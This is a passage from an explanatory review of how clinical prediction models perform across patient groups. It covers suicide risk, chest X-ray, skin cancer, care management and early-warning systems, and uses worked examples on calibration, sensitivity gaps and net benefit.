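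The alternative at this service was screening by questionnaire and history, which had identified 32% of attempts and none of the deaths. When set to catch about the same share of attempts, the network's model was no more efficient than screening. Staff would have to evaluate about 50 flagged visits to find one that preceded an attempt, compared with 39 for screening, and the margins of error overlap. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to catch more attempts. To catch 70%, they would have to evaluate about 123 flagged visits for each one that preceded an attempt.

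Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in the newest test, *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, which applied the same network's models to 755,322 visits in Massachusetts. AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health clinics. At its default threshold, the model detected 3% of the attempts in the mental health clinics. Retraining on local records raised the AUC there to as much as 0.92. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers split the data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both the training and the test records.

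Josselyn and colleagues also report sensitivities of zero for Black patients in some tests and call this unfair treatment. Their primary care test data included only one Black patient who attempted suicide, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%. The mental health data included twelve such patients. With so few cases, the hospital can't yet tell whether its models work for Black patients, which is itself a problem.

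Some of the clearer gaps are between men and women. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* audited models on 1.2 million outpatients in the Boston area and found limited evidence of differences by race alone, but better results for white men than for white or Hispanic women on every measure. In a group of American veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, 92% of whom were men, a model using administrative records had an AUC of 0.57 for men and 0.49 for women, the latter no better than guessing. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) reported that a newer type of neural network raised these to 0.62 and 0.56. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, a July 2026 study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found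 similar error rates and calibration for Black and white patients.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Also in 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues audited neural networks trained on three public collections totaling about 700,000 chest X-rays. They measured how often a model labeled a sick person's X-ray "no finding", an error that could leave that person waiting if a hospital used the model to sort its queue. In the collection from Boston, about two thirds of the data came from white patients, 19% from Black patients and 6% from Hispanic patients. The models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid. They missed it even more often in some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

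Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models classified these patients as healthy too often, since a model that was just less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that flaws in the data could produce the same pattern, because the automated labels contain mistakes and the groups differed in how common illness was. With a single threshold for everyone, a group with lower scores will have more missed cases and fewer false alarms even if the model is accurate, as a worked example below shows.

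A 2025 audit by Yang and colleagues compared radiologists with CheXzero, a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of from labels. Compared with the radiologists, CheXzero missed disease more often in marginalized groups, and the gap was largest for patients in more than one such group, such as Black women. If those patients' X-rays were simply harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar trouble. The problem therefore persists beyond the older models in which researchers first found it. Training on synthetic images, described earlier, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

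### Skin cancer on dark skin

Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford patients, each diagnosed by biopsy. They matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin by age, sex, type of diagnosis and date, so these factors could explain little of any gap in a model's performance between the two groups. The collection included 208 photographs of light skin, 49 showing cancer, and 207 of dark skin, 48 showing cancer.

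One algorithm found 69% of the cancers on light skin (34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (11 of 48). A second found 41% and 12%, and a third found few cancers on either. Dermatologists who looked at the same photographs also did worse on dark skin, with a sensitivity of 59% compared with 72% on light skin, so part of the difficulty may lie in the photographs or in medical training. But the first algorithm's gap was more than three times theirs. The gap closed when the researchers trained the algorithms further on some of the new photographs, which suggests that the training data was a major cause.

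In 2024, Groh and colleagues tested a model that they had built to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. In an online experiment, they showed 364 photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Without help, both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The model's suggestions made both groups more accurate overall but widened the gap between skin tones among primary care doctors, which an audit of the model alone would not have predicted.

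### Small gaps and mixed results

In transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, misfolded protein stiffens the heart. Doctors often miss the disease for years, and more often in Black patients. In *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025) compared four algorithms for detecting it in patients with heart failure at a Chicago health system. A model based on billing codes had an AUC of 0.49, so they dropped it before the audit. The other three were a simple points score and two neural networks that analyze ultrasound videos of the heart. The audit covered 103 white and 59 Black patients with the disease, along with 2,563 white and 243 Black patients without it.

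| | Sensitivity, white | Sensitivity, Black | Specificity, white | Specificity, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo score | 64% | 68% | 86% | 86% |
| EchoNet-LVH | 56% | 54% | 99% | 96% |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | 83% | 88% | 92% | 82% |

Hourmozdi and colleagues judged the models mainly by missed cases, because missed diagnosis is the existing injustice, and concluded that the risk of racial bias was low. Focusing on missed cases seems reasonable, although EchoGo gave false alarms to 18% of Black patients without the disease and 8% of white patients without it. EchoGo also flagged Black patients nearly three times as often as white patients, which would violate a rule that every group be flagged at the same rate. But 20% of the Black patients in the study had the disease, compared with 4% of the white patients. EchoGo's flags were correct about 54% of the time for Black patients and 29% of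 the time for white patients.

The audit included only 176 of 240 confirmed cases, largely because one or both of the video models gave no prediction for the rest, partly because of poor image quality and short clips. If EchoGo had missed all the excluded cases, its sensitivity would be about 62% instead of 85%. The table also would not show whether some groups' scans were unusable more often than others'.

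The audit also included fewer than ten Hispanic patients with the disease, so one patient could change the model's measured sensitivity for that group by more than 10 percentage points. An audit this small can find no significant difference between groups even when the model performs worse for one of them. *P-WIN deployment*, an October 2026 study of a warning system for children in intensive care, describes the system as fair, although it caught 83% of emergencies in white children and 57% in Black children.

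*Evaluating equity in performance* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) audited a model that estimates whether someone in hospital will die within six months. A high score prompts a palliative care consultation about pain relief, symptoms and the patient's wishes. Across 58,464 admissions to three city hospitals, the audit found no consistent differences between groups in AUC, calibration or average squared error. But the false negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the false positive rate was 6.0 points lower. Overall accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model favored them.

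Age is the likely mechanism, because being younger lowers the score a good deal and the Black patients were younger on average. The same pattern appeared in Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid and people from poorer zip codes. A 2025 model for finding palliative needs in prisons had its lowest sensitivity for Hispanic people. *Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults* reports a sensitivity of 40% for Hispanic, 49% for Black and 51% for white people at a threshold of 5% for death within two years, with overlapping margins of error.

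### How a perfectly calibrated model produces a gap

A model can be well calibrated in two groups and still have different sensitivity in each, because calibration is measured among people with the same score, while sensitivity also depends on how many people have each score. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 4% and 40%, and each score exactly matches the actual rate in both groups. The threshold is 10%, and each group has 1,000 people.

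| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 4% | 500 | 900 |
| ...who have the disease | 20 | 36 |
| People who score 40% | 500 | 100 |
| ...who have the disease | 200 | 40 |
| **Sensitivity** | 91% | 53% |
| **Specificity** | 62% | 94% |
| **AUC** | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The model misses 47% of the cases in group B and 9% in group A. Yet every score is correct, and the model flags everyone whose risk is above the threshold. Its sensitivity is lower in group B because a larger share of that group's cases occur among people at low risk. The AUCs are nearly equal, as they were in the palliative care audit.

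A manager could make the sensitivities equal only by treating some people wrongly. Raising group B's sensitivity to 91% would mean flagging about 727 people whose risk is 4%. This would find 29 more cases but add 698 false alarms, or 24 per case, when using a 10% threshold means accepting at most nine. Lowering group A's sensitivity to 53% would mean not flagging 210 people whose risk is 40%, of whom 84 are ill.

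The made-up clinic at the start had a similar gap, but there the cause was that the model underestimated risk in group B. The sensitivities alone are not enough to tell the two situations apart.

#### The argument against equal performance

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that a performance gap between groups is not enough to show that a model is unfair. They consider a case where the data represent the population, the labels are correct, and the model makes the best possible prediction from the recorded facts, including group membership. This model is calibrated in every group. But groups that live in different conditions usually have different distributions of risk, and most performance measures depend on that distribution, so even this model will generally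 have unequal sensitivity, specificity and average error. More data or a better algorithm may therefore not remove the gap.

Conversely, a model can have equal error rates across groups and still fail one of them. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both group A and group B. Each group has 1,000 people, and the disease affects 5% of group A and 30% of group B. A model that uses only the test result has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, which many audits would count as a success. It predicts a 4.5% risk for everyone with a negative result, but the true risk is 1.2% in group A and 8.7% in group B. If doctors treat only people with a predicted risk of at least 5%, the 690 people in group B with negative results go untreated, although their true risk is above the threshold. Of these, 60 are ill.

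Pfohl and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider why the groups differ before choosing what to compare. Sometimes people with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group, but the groups differ in those characteristics, as when one group is older. Comparing people with similar characteristics should then make the gap disappear. In other cases, the disease looks the same in everyone who has it but is more common in one group, as in the last example. A model that ignores group membership will then treat sick people alike and healthy people alike, but the same score will correspond to different risks in different groups. Often neither description fits, and even the best model will show a gap unless auditors compare people with the same score.

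They propose a weighted comparison to check these explanations. The auditor reweights the whole population until it resembles the group in some respect, such as age and blood pressure, then compares the group's results with the weighted results. In the worked example, weighting by score would remove the whole gap, because if group A also had 900 people at 4% and 100 at 40%, its sensitivity would be 53% too. If a gap remained after weighting by score, the same score would mean different risks in different groups, so the model would be miscalibrated for at least one of them.

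Comparing matched patients should supplement the ordinary audit, not replace it. Suppose a model learned from so few older patients that it predicts badly for all of them, whatever their race. If one racial group is older, matching on age will remove the gap between races and make the model appear fair. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their mathematics describes the best possible models, but under-representation matters mostly because it produces worse ones.

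The researchers tested the method on California census records by predicting who earned over $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded facts explained much of the gap between racial groups for income but generally not for insurance. Adding race improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. The income model remained miscalibrated for a small category called "Other" even with race as an input, possibly because the group had few records. Fitting separate models fixed the miscalibration.

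*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, an emergency department study from August 2026, found generally good calibration in every racial group, but a sensitivity of 65% for white patients, 54% for Black patients and 49% for Hispanic patients. Adding race as an input left sensitivity at 65% for white patients and lowered it to 43% for Black patients and 39% for Hispanic patients. Such gaps can be hard to interpret. The calibration suggests that the model reflected how often each group was admitted, but admission is a doctor's decision, and a model that reproduced unfair decisions would still look calibrated.

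### When the test data share the fault

Everything so far assumes that the audit's data represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. If the data do not, both the ordinary and the weighted comparison can give wrong results. Pfohl and colleagues show that whether they do depends on how people come to be in the records.

A model that uses age can still learn the right risks when older people are under-represented in the data, as long as sick and healthy people of the same age are equally likely to be included. The same is true of a model that uses race when one racial group is under-represented, provided there are enough records to learn from. The model can learn the wrong risks when illness itself affects who gets recorded, and the problem is worse when this effect differs between groups.

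In one of the paper's simulations, healthy people in both groups have an 80% chance of entering the records. Sick people have a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other, perhaps because the second group has less access to care. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in each group are sick and that the groups don't otherwise differ.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 20% |
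| Sick people in the records | 100 | 50 |
| Healthy people in the records | 640 | 640 |
| Risk in the records | 13.5% | 7.2% |

A model fitted separately to each group's records would predict a risk of 13.5% for the first group and 7.2% for the second. An audit using held-out records from the same source would find perfect calibration. At a threshold of 10%, doctors would treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second, though both groups have the same actual risk. An auditor who noticed the difference might mistake it for a real difference in disease.

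An auditor cannot detect the error from these records alone, because the missing patients are also missing from the test data. The auditor needs outside information, such as a death register or a survey that examines people who do not attend clinics. Suicides recorded as accidents cause a similar problem, except that these people are in the data with the wrong outcome. The skin study partly avoided these problems because every photograph had a laboratory diagnosis from a biopsy, but it included only people whose doctor had ordered one.

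### Benefit gained and benefit missed

In a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. Researchers had designed only 18 of them for health care, and only one measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. The reviewers criticize the field for relying on measures that depend on a threshold and for giving too little attention to statistical uncertainty and to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 prominent papers on heart disease and COVID-19 models and found that none used any fairness metrics.

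The usual measure of utility is net benefit, which Coots and colleagues used in a slightly different form. A true positive counts as 1, and the threshold *t* sets the price of a false positive:

net benefit = (true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives) / number of people

At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit calculation subtracts 1/9 of a true positive for each false positive. In the example with two calibrated scores, group A has 200 true positives and 300 false positives per 1,000 people, for a net benefit of 167. Group B has 40 true positives and 60 false positives per 1,000, for a net benefit of 33. Group A gains five times as much because it has five times as many people at high risk.

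If the clinic equalized sensitivity by flagging the extra 727 people in group B, the net benefit there would fall from 33 to −15, which is worse than having no model. Lowering group A's sensitivity to match group B's would reduce group A's net benefit by about 70 units and leave group B's unchanged.

Missed benefit is the difference between what a group gets and what it could get from a better model. In the example with equal error rates, treating the 690 people in group B who tested negative would add 60 true positives and 630 false positives. At a 5% threshold, each false positive cancels 1/19 of the benefit of a true positive, so the group misses a net benefit equal to about 27 true positives per 1,000 people. This harm occurred even though sensitivity was the same in both groups. In the other example, sensitivity differed widely between the groups, but no better decision was available.

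Ordinary net benefit ignores how each group was doing before the model arrived. A policy of treating nobody scores zero for everyone, although it hurts a group with more disease more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, add that starting point back:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

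Here π is the share of the group that has or will develop the disease, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. The score is 1 for a group in which nobody is ill and 0 for one in which everyone is ill and untreated.

The test case was a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a program on diet and exercise. The data came from 477,558 UK Biobank volunteers, of whom 2.1% were Asian and 1.6% Black. The threshold was a 15% risk over five years, and λ was 0.58, a value taken from a trial of such a program. The table gives scores per 10,000 people.

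| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,801 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model with ethnicity as an input | 9,808 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 25 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people shrank by 48 units, where one unit is the difference between an untreated healthy person and an untreated ill one. Without ethnicity as an input, the model underestimated risk for Asian people, and their gain was 32 units smaller (95% confidence interval 16 to 49). This loss is equivalent to about 32 cases of diabetes per 10,000 people, and is over half of the benefit the model could have brought them.

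Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tested a deliberately poor policy that referred a random 5% of people, which gave every group the same chance of referral. The policy harmed both white and Asian people, because most of those referred did not need the program, and this harm narrowed the gap between the two groups by 25 units. A hospital that aimed only to shrink the gap could count this as progress.

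In a second test, a model chose people for lung cancer scans at a threshold of 1.5%. Adding neighborhood deprivation as an input made no meaningful difference. The most deprived fifth gained the most, but only about 5 units per 10,000, partly because the researchers assumed that screening prevents only a fifth of lung cancer deaths. When they limited scans to 1% or 3% of people, a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth improved that group's score and reduced the total only slightly.

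These figures depend on the threshold and on λ, which was the same for all groups. They are correct only if everyone who is referred attends. If only half of the Asian people flagged by the diabetes model attended the program, their gain would fall from 55 units to about 28, but no measure of the model's accuracy would change.

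## Studies of prediction tools in everyday use

A correct score may fail to improve a patient's health because the patient does not attend, staff ignore an alert, a program runs out of places, or the score predicts something other than what the patient needs. Researchers can study most of these problems only in tools that health systems already run. Such studies are uncommon, partly because companies own many of the tools and keep their workings secret.

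### Care management and the wrong label

Large American health systems offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, the algorithm mentioned earlier that used cost as its label. Tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates at the time.

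The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the academic hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the program. Doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

Outside auditors usually see only a commercial tool's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs and label of the tool they studied, and they could link its scores to the later health of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with equal scores.

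Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared the scores with costs, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict, would have found good calibration.

The scores did not reflect the difference in illness because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

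#### Why more records would not have helped

The algorithm failed because its label was the cost of care, not because its training data had too few Black patients. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of care a year for white patients and $4,000 for Black patients, and that the program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000. A white patient would qualify with four conditions, but a Black patient would need five. Adding ten times as many Black patients to the data would not fix the problem, because the model would only estimate the $4,000 more precisely. It can do this without data on race because last year's bills already reflect the lower spending.

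The repair supports this explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

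| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A program that aims both to save money and to keep people well could justify using any of these labels. Their overall performance differs by only a few percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row.

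The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the two teams planned to build this label into a later version of the product. The 84% reduction comes from a test on stored data and does not measure what happened to patients afterward.

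#### Who got a place

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to swap were equally ill.

A real algorithm would probably not change enrolment that much. The simulation used how ill each patient turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance. It also swapped in only Black patients, so sick white patients below the cutoff never gained a place. The model that predicted chronic conditions is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve, and 26.7% of its top group were Black.

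Doctors made the final decision about many patients but seem to have done little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9%.

All of these figures count places in a program, so they show how much help the excluded patients missed. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much healthier those patients would have been with a place.

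### A warning score that nobody saw

Hospitals also use scores to find patients on ordinary wards who are about to become much sicker. Epic, a company that sells medical-record software, released its Deterioration Index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The index scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. As of 2023, Epic did not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. It also did not publish detailed information about the patients in the training data, so outsiders could not tell whether any group was under-represented.

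*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested the index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. The hospitals ran it without showing staff the scores, which makes errors easier to count because no alert led to treatment that might have prevented the outcome. The study covered 13,918 hospital stays in early 2021. In 10.3% of them, the patient deteriorated, which meant going on a ventilator, moving to intensive care or dying.

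The AUC was 0.76 when the researchers used every score to predict deterioration within 12 hours, and 0.69 when they used only the highest score from each stay. To catch half of the cases in the 12-hour analysis, staff would have to review about 48 flagged scores for each one that preceded a deterioration.

For each group, Byrd and colleagues divided the AUC, the sensitivity and the share of flags that were correct by a reference group's values. The combined result was 14.0% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients than for white patients. It was 19.0% worse for people who chose not to give their ethnicity, and 11.0% better for Black and Hispanic patients.

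The gap in sensitivity was larger than the combined figure suggests. Sensitivity for American Indian or Alaska Native patients was only 0.64 times that for white patients, but their AUC was slightly higher than white patients', which raised the average. As with the suicide model's scores for Black patients, the ranking within the group was reasonably good, but too few scores reached the threshold.

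The evidence for the gap is thin, because only 33 stays by American Indian or Alaska Native patients involved a deterioration. If the index caught 50% of cases among white patients, a ratio of 0.64 would mean it caught about 11 of the 33 instead of 16 or 17. The 95% confidence interval around 11 out of 33 runs from about 20% to 50%, so chance could account for the difference. Byrd and colleagues ran no formal tests and call their subgroup results exploratory. The gap for patients under 60 was wider and rests on far more cases. The index's sensitivity for them was 0.56 times its sensitivity for older patients.

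One explanation in the paper is that the hospitals may have moved white patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Because a transfer counts as an outcome, this difference in care could look like an error in the model. But a delay should have had the opposite effect on sensitivity, because the delayed patients' scores would have had longer to rise as they got sicker, and the index should have caught more of them before the transfer.

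It is also unclear whether the missed alerts would have helped anyone. The researchers read the records of 50 patients who deteriorated and found no case that staff could clearly have prevented. Most of these patients were already known to be critically ill, or staff had moved them to intensive care for closer observation.

Warning scores other than Epic's also lacked subgroup results. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a 2025 paper about a rival score, notes that most of the scores in use had not been tested by their developers in important subgroups.

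### Overbooking the people who might not come

Some tools would treat a group worse even if every score were right. Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some predict who will not turn up and book two people into the same slot. Samorani explains in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that the patients with the highest predicted risk of missing a visit go into the overbooked slots, where people tend to wait longer. If most of those patients belong to one demographic group, most of the extra waiting falls on that group.

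Suppose a clinic books two patients into one 20-minute slot and each has a 40% chance of not coming. A patient who does come has a 60% chance of finding the other one there, and one of the two then waits 20 minutes. The average wait for patients who turn up is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 minutes, while a patient with their own slot does not have to wait for another patient. Even though the predictions are perfectly calibrated, 60% of the people in shared slots keep their appointments and face this wait because the clinic double-books to make up for other people's absences. Better data about the group would change this only if it helped the clinic tell which of its members would come.

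Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, found that racial gaps in waiting times arise when a clinic feeds such predictions into software that minimizes a combined measure of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. Their remedy was to have the software minimize the racial gap as well. The Living Library's *Overbooked and Overlooked* reports that this removed the gap entirely in both simulated and real-world data, without significantly worsening the combined measure. There must therefore have been schedules that treated the groups equally and performed about as well, but the ordinary method was not designed to look for them.

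These effects are calculated, even when the appointment records are real, because waits under a new schedule cannot be measured until a clinic adopts it and times its patients. INFORMS's press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) reports waits up to 30% longer for Black patients, but does not separate measured waits from computed ones. The mechanism is convincing, but how much longer Black patients have actually waited because of no-show predictions is much less certain.

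### CHARTwatch and the rise in code status orders

CHARTwatch is an early warning system that Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, developed for its own wards. It predicts whether a patient will die in hospital or need intensive care. When the risk is high, it alerts doctors and nurses, who follow a set procedure for reassessing the patient. *From compute to care*, an account of the system's introduction, reports that the software ran 99.6% of the time over 584 days.

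Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated the alert system's effect on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital without randomizing patients. They compared the period with alerts to an earlier period without them, and also tracked other medical wards that had no alerts. The study covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to the comparison wards, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026. University of Toronto (2024) reported a 26% fall in unexpected deaths.

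Colacci and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the system worked equally well for different patient groups. Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighborhood. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients, so more of them had false alarms. After the alerts began, nurses recorded vital signs more often in every group, and doctors prescribed more antibiotics. No group had a statistically significant change in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

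The largest change was in code status orders for homeless patients. These orders tell staff what to do if a patient's heart or breathing stops, including whether to attempt resuscitation. The share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients.

#### Is that a benefit?

The increase in documentation among homeless patients could be considered a benefit because staff normally attempt resuscitation when they have no instructions, whatever the patient would have wanted. Homeless patients had started from a lower level of documentation. The procedure that came with the alerts asked staff to discuss goals of care with high-risk patients, and it may have led to conversations that other patients were already having. A general campaign for better paperwork is a less likely cause because the change occurred only among homeless patients.

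But the figure counts orders without regard to their content. An order can record that a patient wants every treatment, or that staff should not attempt resuscitation. If most of the new orders limited treatment, their value would depend on whether patients understood the choice and made it freely. Someone who is very ill, has no relative present and has had bad experiences in hospitals could agree to less care than they want. To know whether the orders helped or harmed patients, researchers would need to know what the orders contained, who took part in the discussions and whether the patients later stood by their decisions. The rise shows that staff changed what they did for homeless patients, probably in a useful way, but the evidence so far does not show that these patients were better off.

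More discussions of this kind could also lower the count of deaths, because the main outcome was death without palliative care. If an alert leads to a conversation, the patient chooses comfort care, and the patient then dies, that death is not counted. This may be a good outcome for the patient, but it does not mean a life was saved. This is one reason to look at total deaths as well, and Colacci and colleagues found no significant change in total deaths within any group.

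#### What neighborhoods can hide

The hospital did not have reliable data on race, gender identity or language, so Colacci and colleagues used characteristics of each patient's neighborhood, including the share of residents who were newcomers to Canada or belonged to racialized groups. Using neighborhood data in place of individual data tends to make gaps between groups look smaller.

Suppose a system catches 70% of cases among white patients and 50% among racialized patients. If racialized people make up 20% of the patients from one set of neighborhoods and 60% of those from another, the system will catch 66% of cases in the first set and 58% in the second. The 20-point gap between racial groups shrinks to 8 points when neighborhoods are compared, and a study with few deaths could easily miss a gap that small. The similar results across neighborhoods are therefore only weak evidence that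 CHARTwatch works equally well for patients of different races.

### CONCERN, a randomized trial

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes. The CONCERN model uses this pattern as a warning sign. It calculates a risk score from how often and when nurses make their assessments, and updates it every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A green, yellow or red icon then appears beside the patient's name in the electronic record.

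*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial covering 60,893 hospital stays at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units to show the system's icon, while the others continued as usual. Death rates were 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as about one fewer death for every 250 patients.

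After adjustment for differences between patients, those on units with the icon died at a rate about 36% lower at any given point in their stay than patients on units without it (hazard ratio 0.644; 95% confidence interval for the reduction, 22% to 47%). They were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which may mean that staff acted sooner.

The analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event, so it did not count deaths after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Units with the icon transferred more patients, so some of their deaths could be missing from the comparison. The missing deaths are unlikely to explain the whole result. Units with the icon had 181 deaths, 133 fewer than the 314 they would have had at the other units' death rate. They had about 60 to 100 extra transfers, depending on whether one adjusts for differences between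 patients, and not all of those patients would have died.

#### Patients whose main language was not English

In *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Lee, Cato and colleagues reanalyzed the trial's data in 2025 to compare groups of patients. They first checked whether clinicians opened the screen that explains a patient's score more often for some groups than for others, and found no significant differences by sex, race, ethnicity or language. This only partly measures attention, because staff can see the colored icon without opening the screen.

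The effect on deaths was similar in most groups, but it was larger for patients whose main language was not English. Their hazard ratio was 0.419 (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.610). If the two language groups together produced the overall ratio of 0.644, the ratio for English speakers must have been around 0.75. If 9.5 in every 1,000 patients in each group would have died without the icon, it would have prevented about 5.5 deaths per 1,000 patients with another main language and 2.4 per 1,000 English speakers.

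This result is encouraging for a group that often fares badly in hospital. One plausible explanation is that patients who can't easily describe new symptoms to a doctor may depend more on a nurse who notices them, and the icon makes the nurse's concern visible to the whole team. Nobody has tested this explanation. The system could also disadvantage some patients if nurses checked on them less often, because their scores would stay low.

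The language difference is more likely real than not, but it may well be smaller than the trial found. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, does not list a comparison between patient groups among its objectives. When researchers compare many groups after a trial, some differences will appear by chance. The p-value for the language difference was 0.0082. If the icon worked equally well for everyone, four independent comparisons would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one result this extreme, and ten would have about an 8% chance.

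Similar results in the other groups are also weaker evidence than they appear. The analysis included 446 deaths. A group with a tenth of them would have about 45, and a hazard ratio of 0.64 for that group would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.36 to 1.17. If CONCERN had no benefit for such a group, the trial would probably not detect that.

### What the designs can and cannot separate

An audit is the cheapest of these designs, and a hospital system can do one itself. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) describes such an audit of two models in the records of New York City's public hospitals. Routine statistical tracking applies the same checks over time. An audit can find the group that a score fails, but it reveals the consequences only when a fixed rule connects the score to a decision. Obermeyer and colleagues could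 identify who lost a place, because the program admitted people above a known cutoff. In the study by Byrd and colleagues, nobody acted on the scores, so there was no such link.

The study of CHARTwatch did follow what happened to patients, but it compared two periods, so other changes between them could be mistaken for effects of the alerts. The alerts ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals. Colacci and colleagues left out patients with COVID-19 and weighted the data to make the patients in the two periods similar, but this does not account for changes in staffing or working habits. The alerts also began at the same time as the new procedure. If the procedure, rather than the alerts, prompted the discussions with homeless patients, a hospital might get the same result without a predictive model.

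Randomization removes most of these doubts about CONCERN's effect within each group, because chance decided which units showed the icon. But it does not explain why the effect differs between groups. Patients whose main language is not English may also differ in age, illness or hospital, and any of these differences could be why they benefited more.

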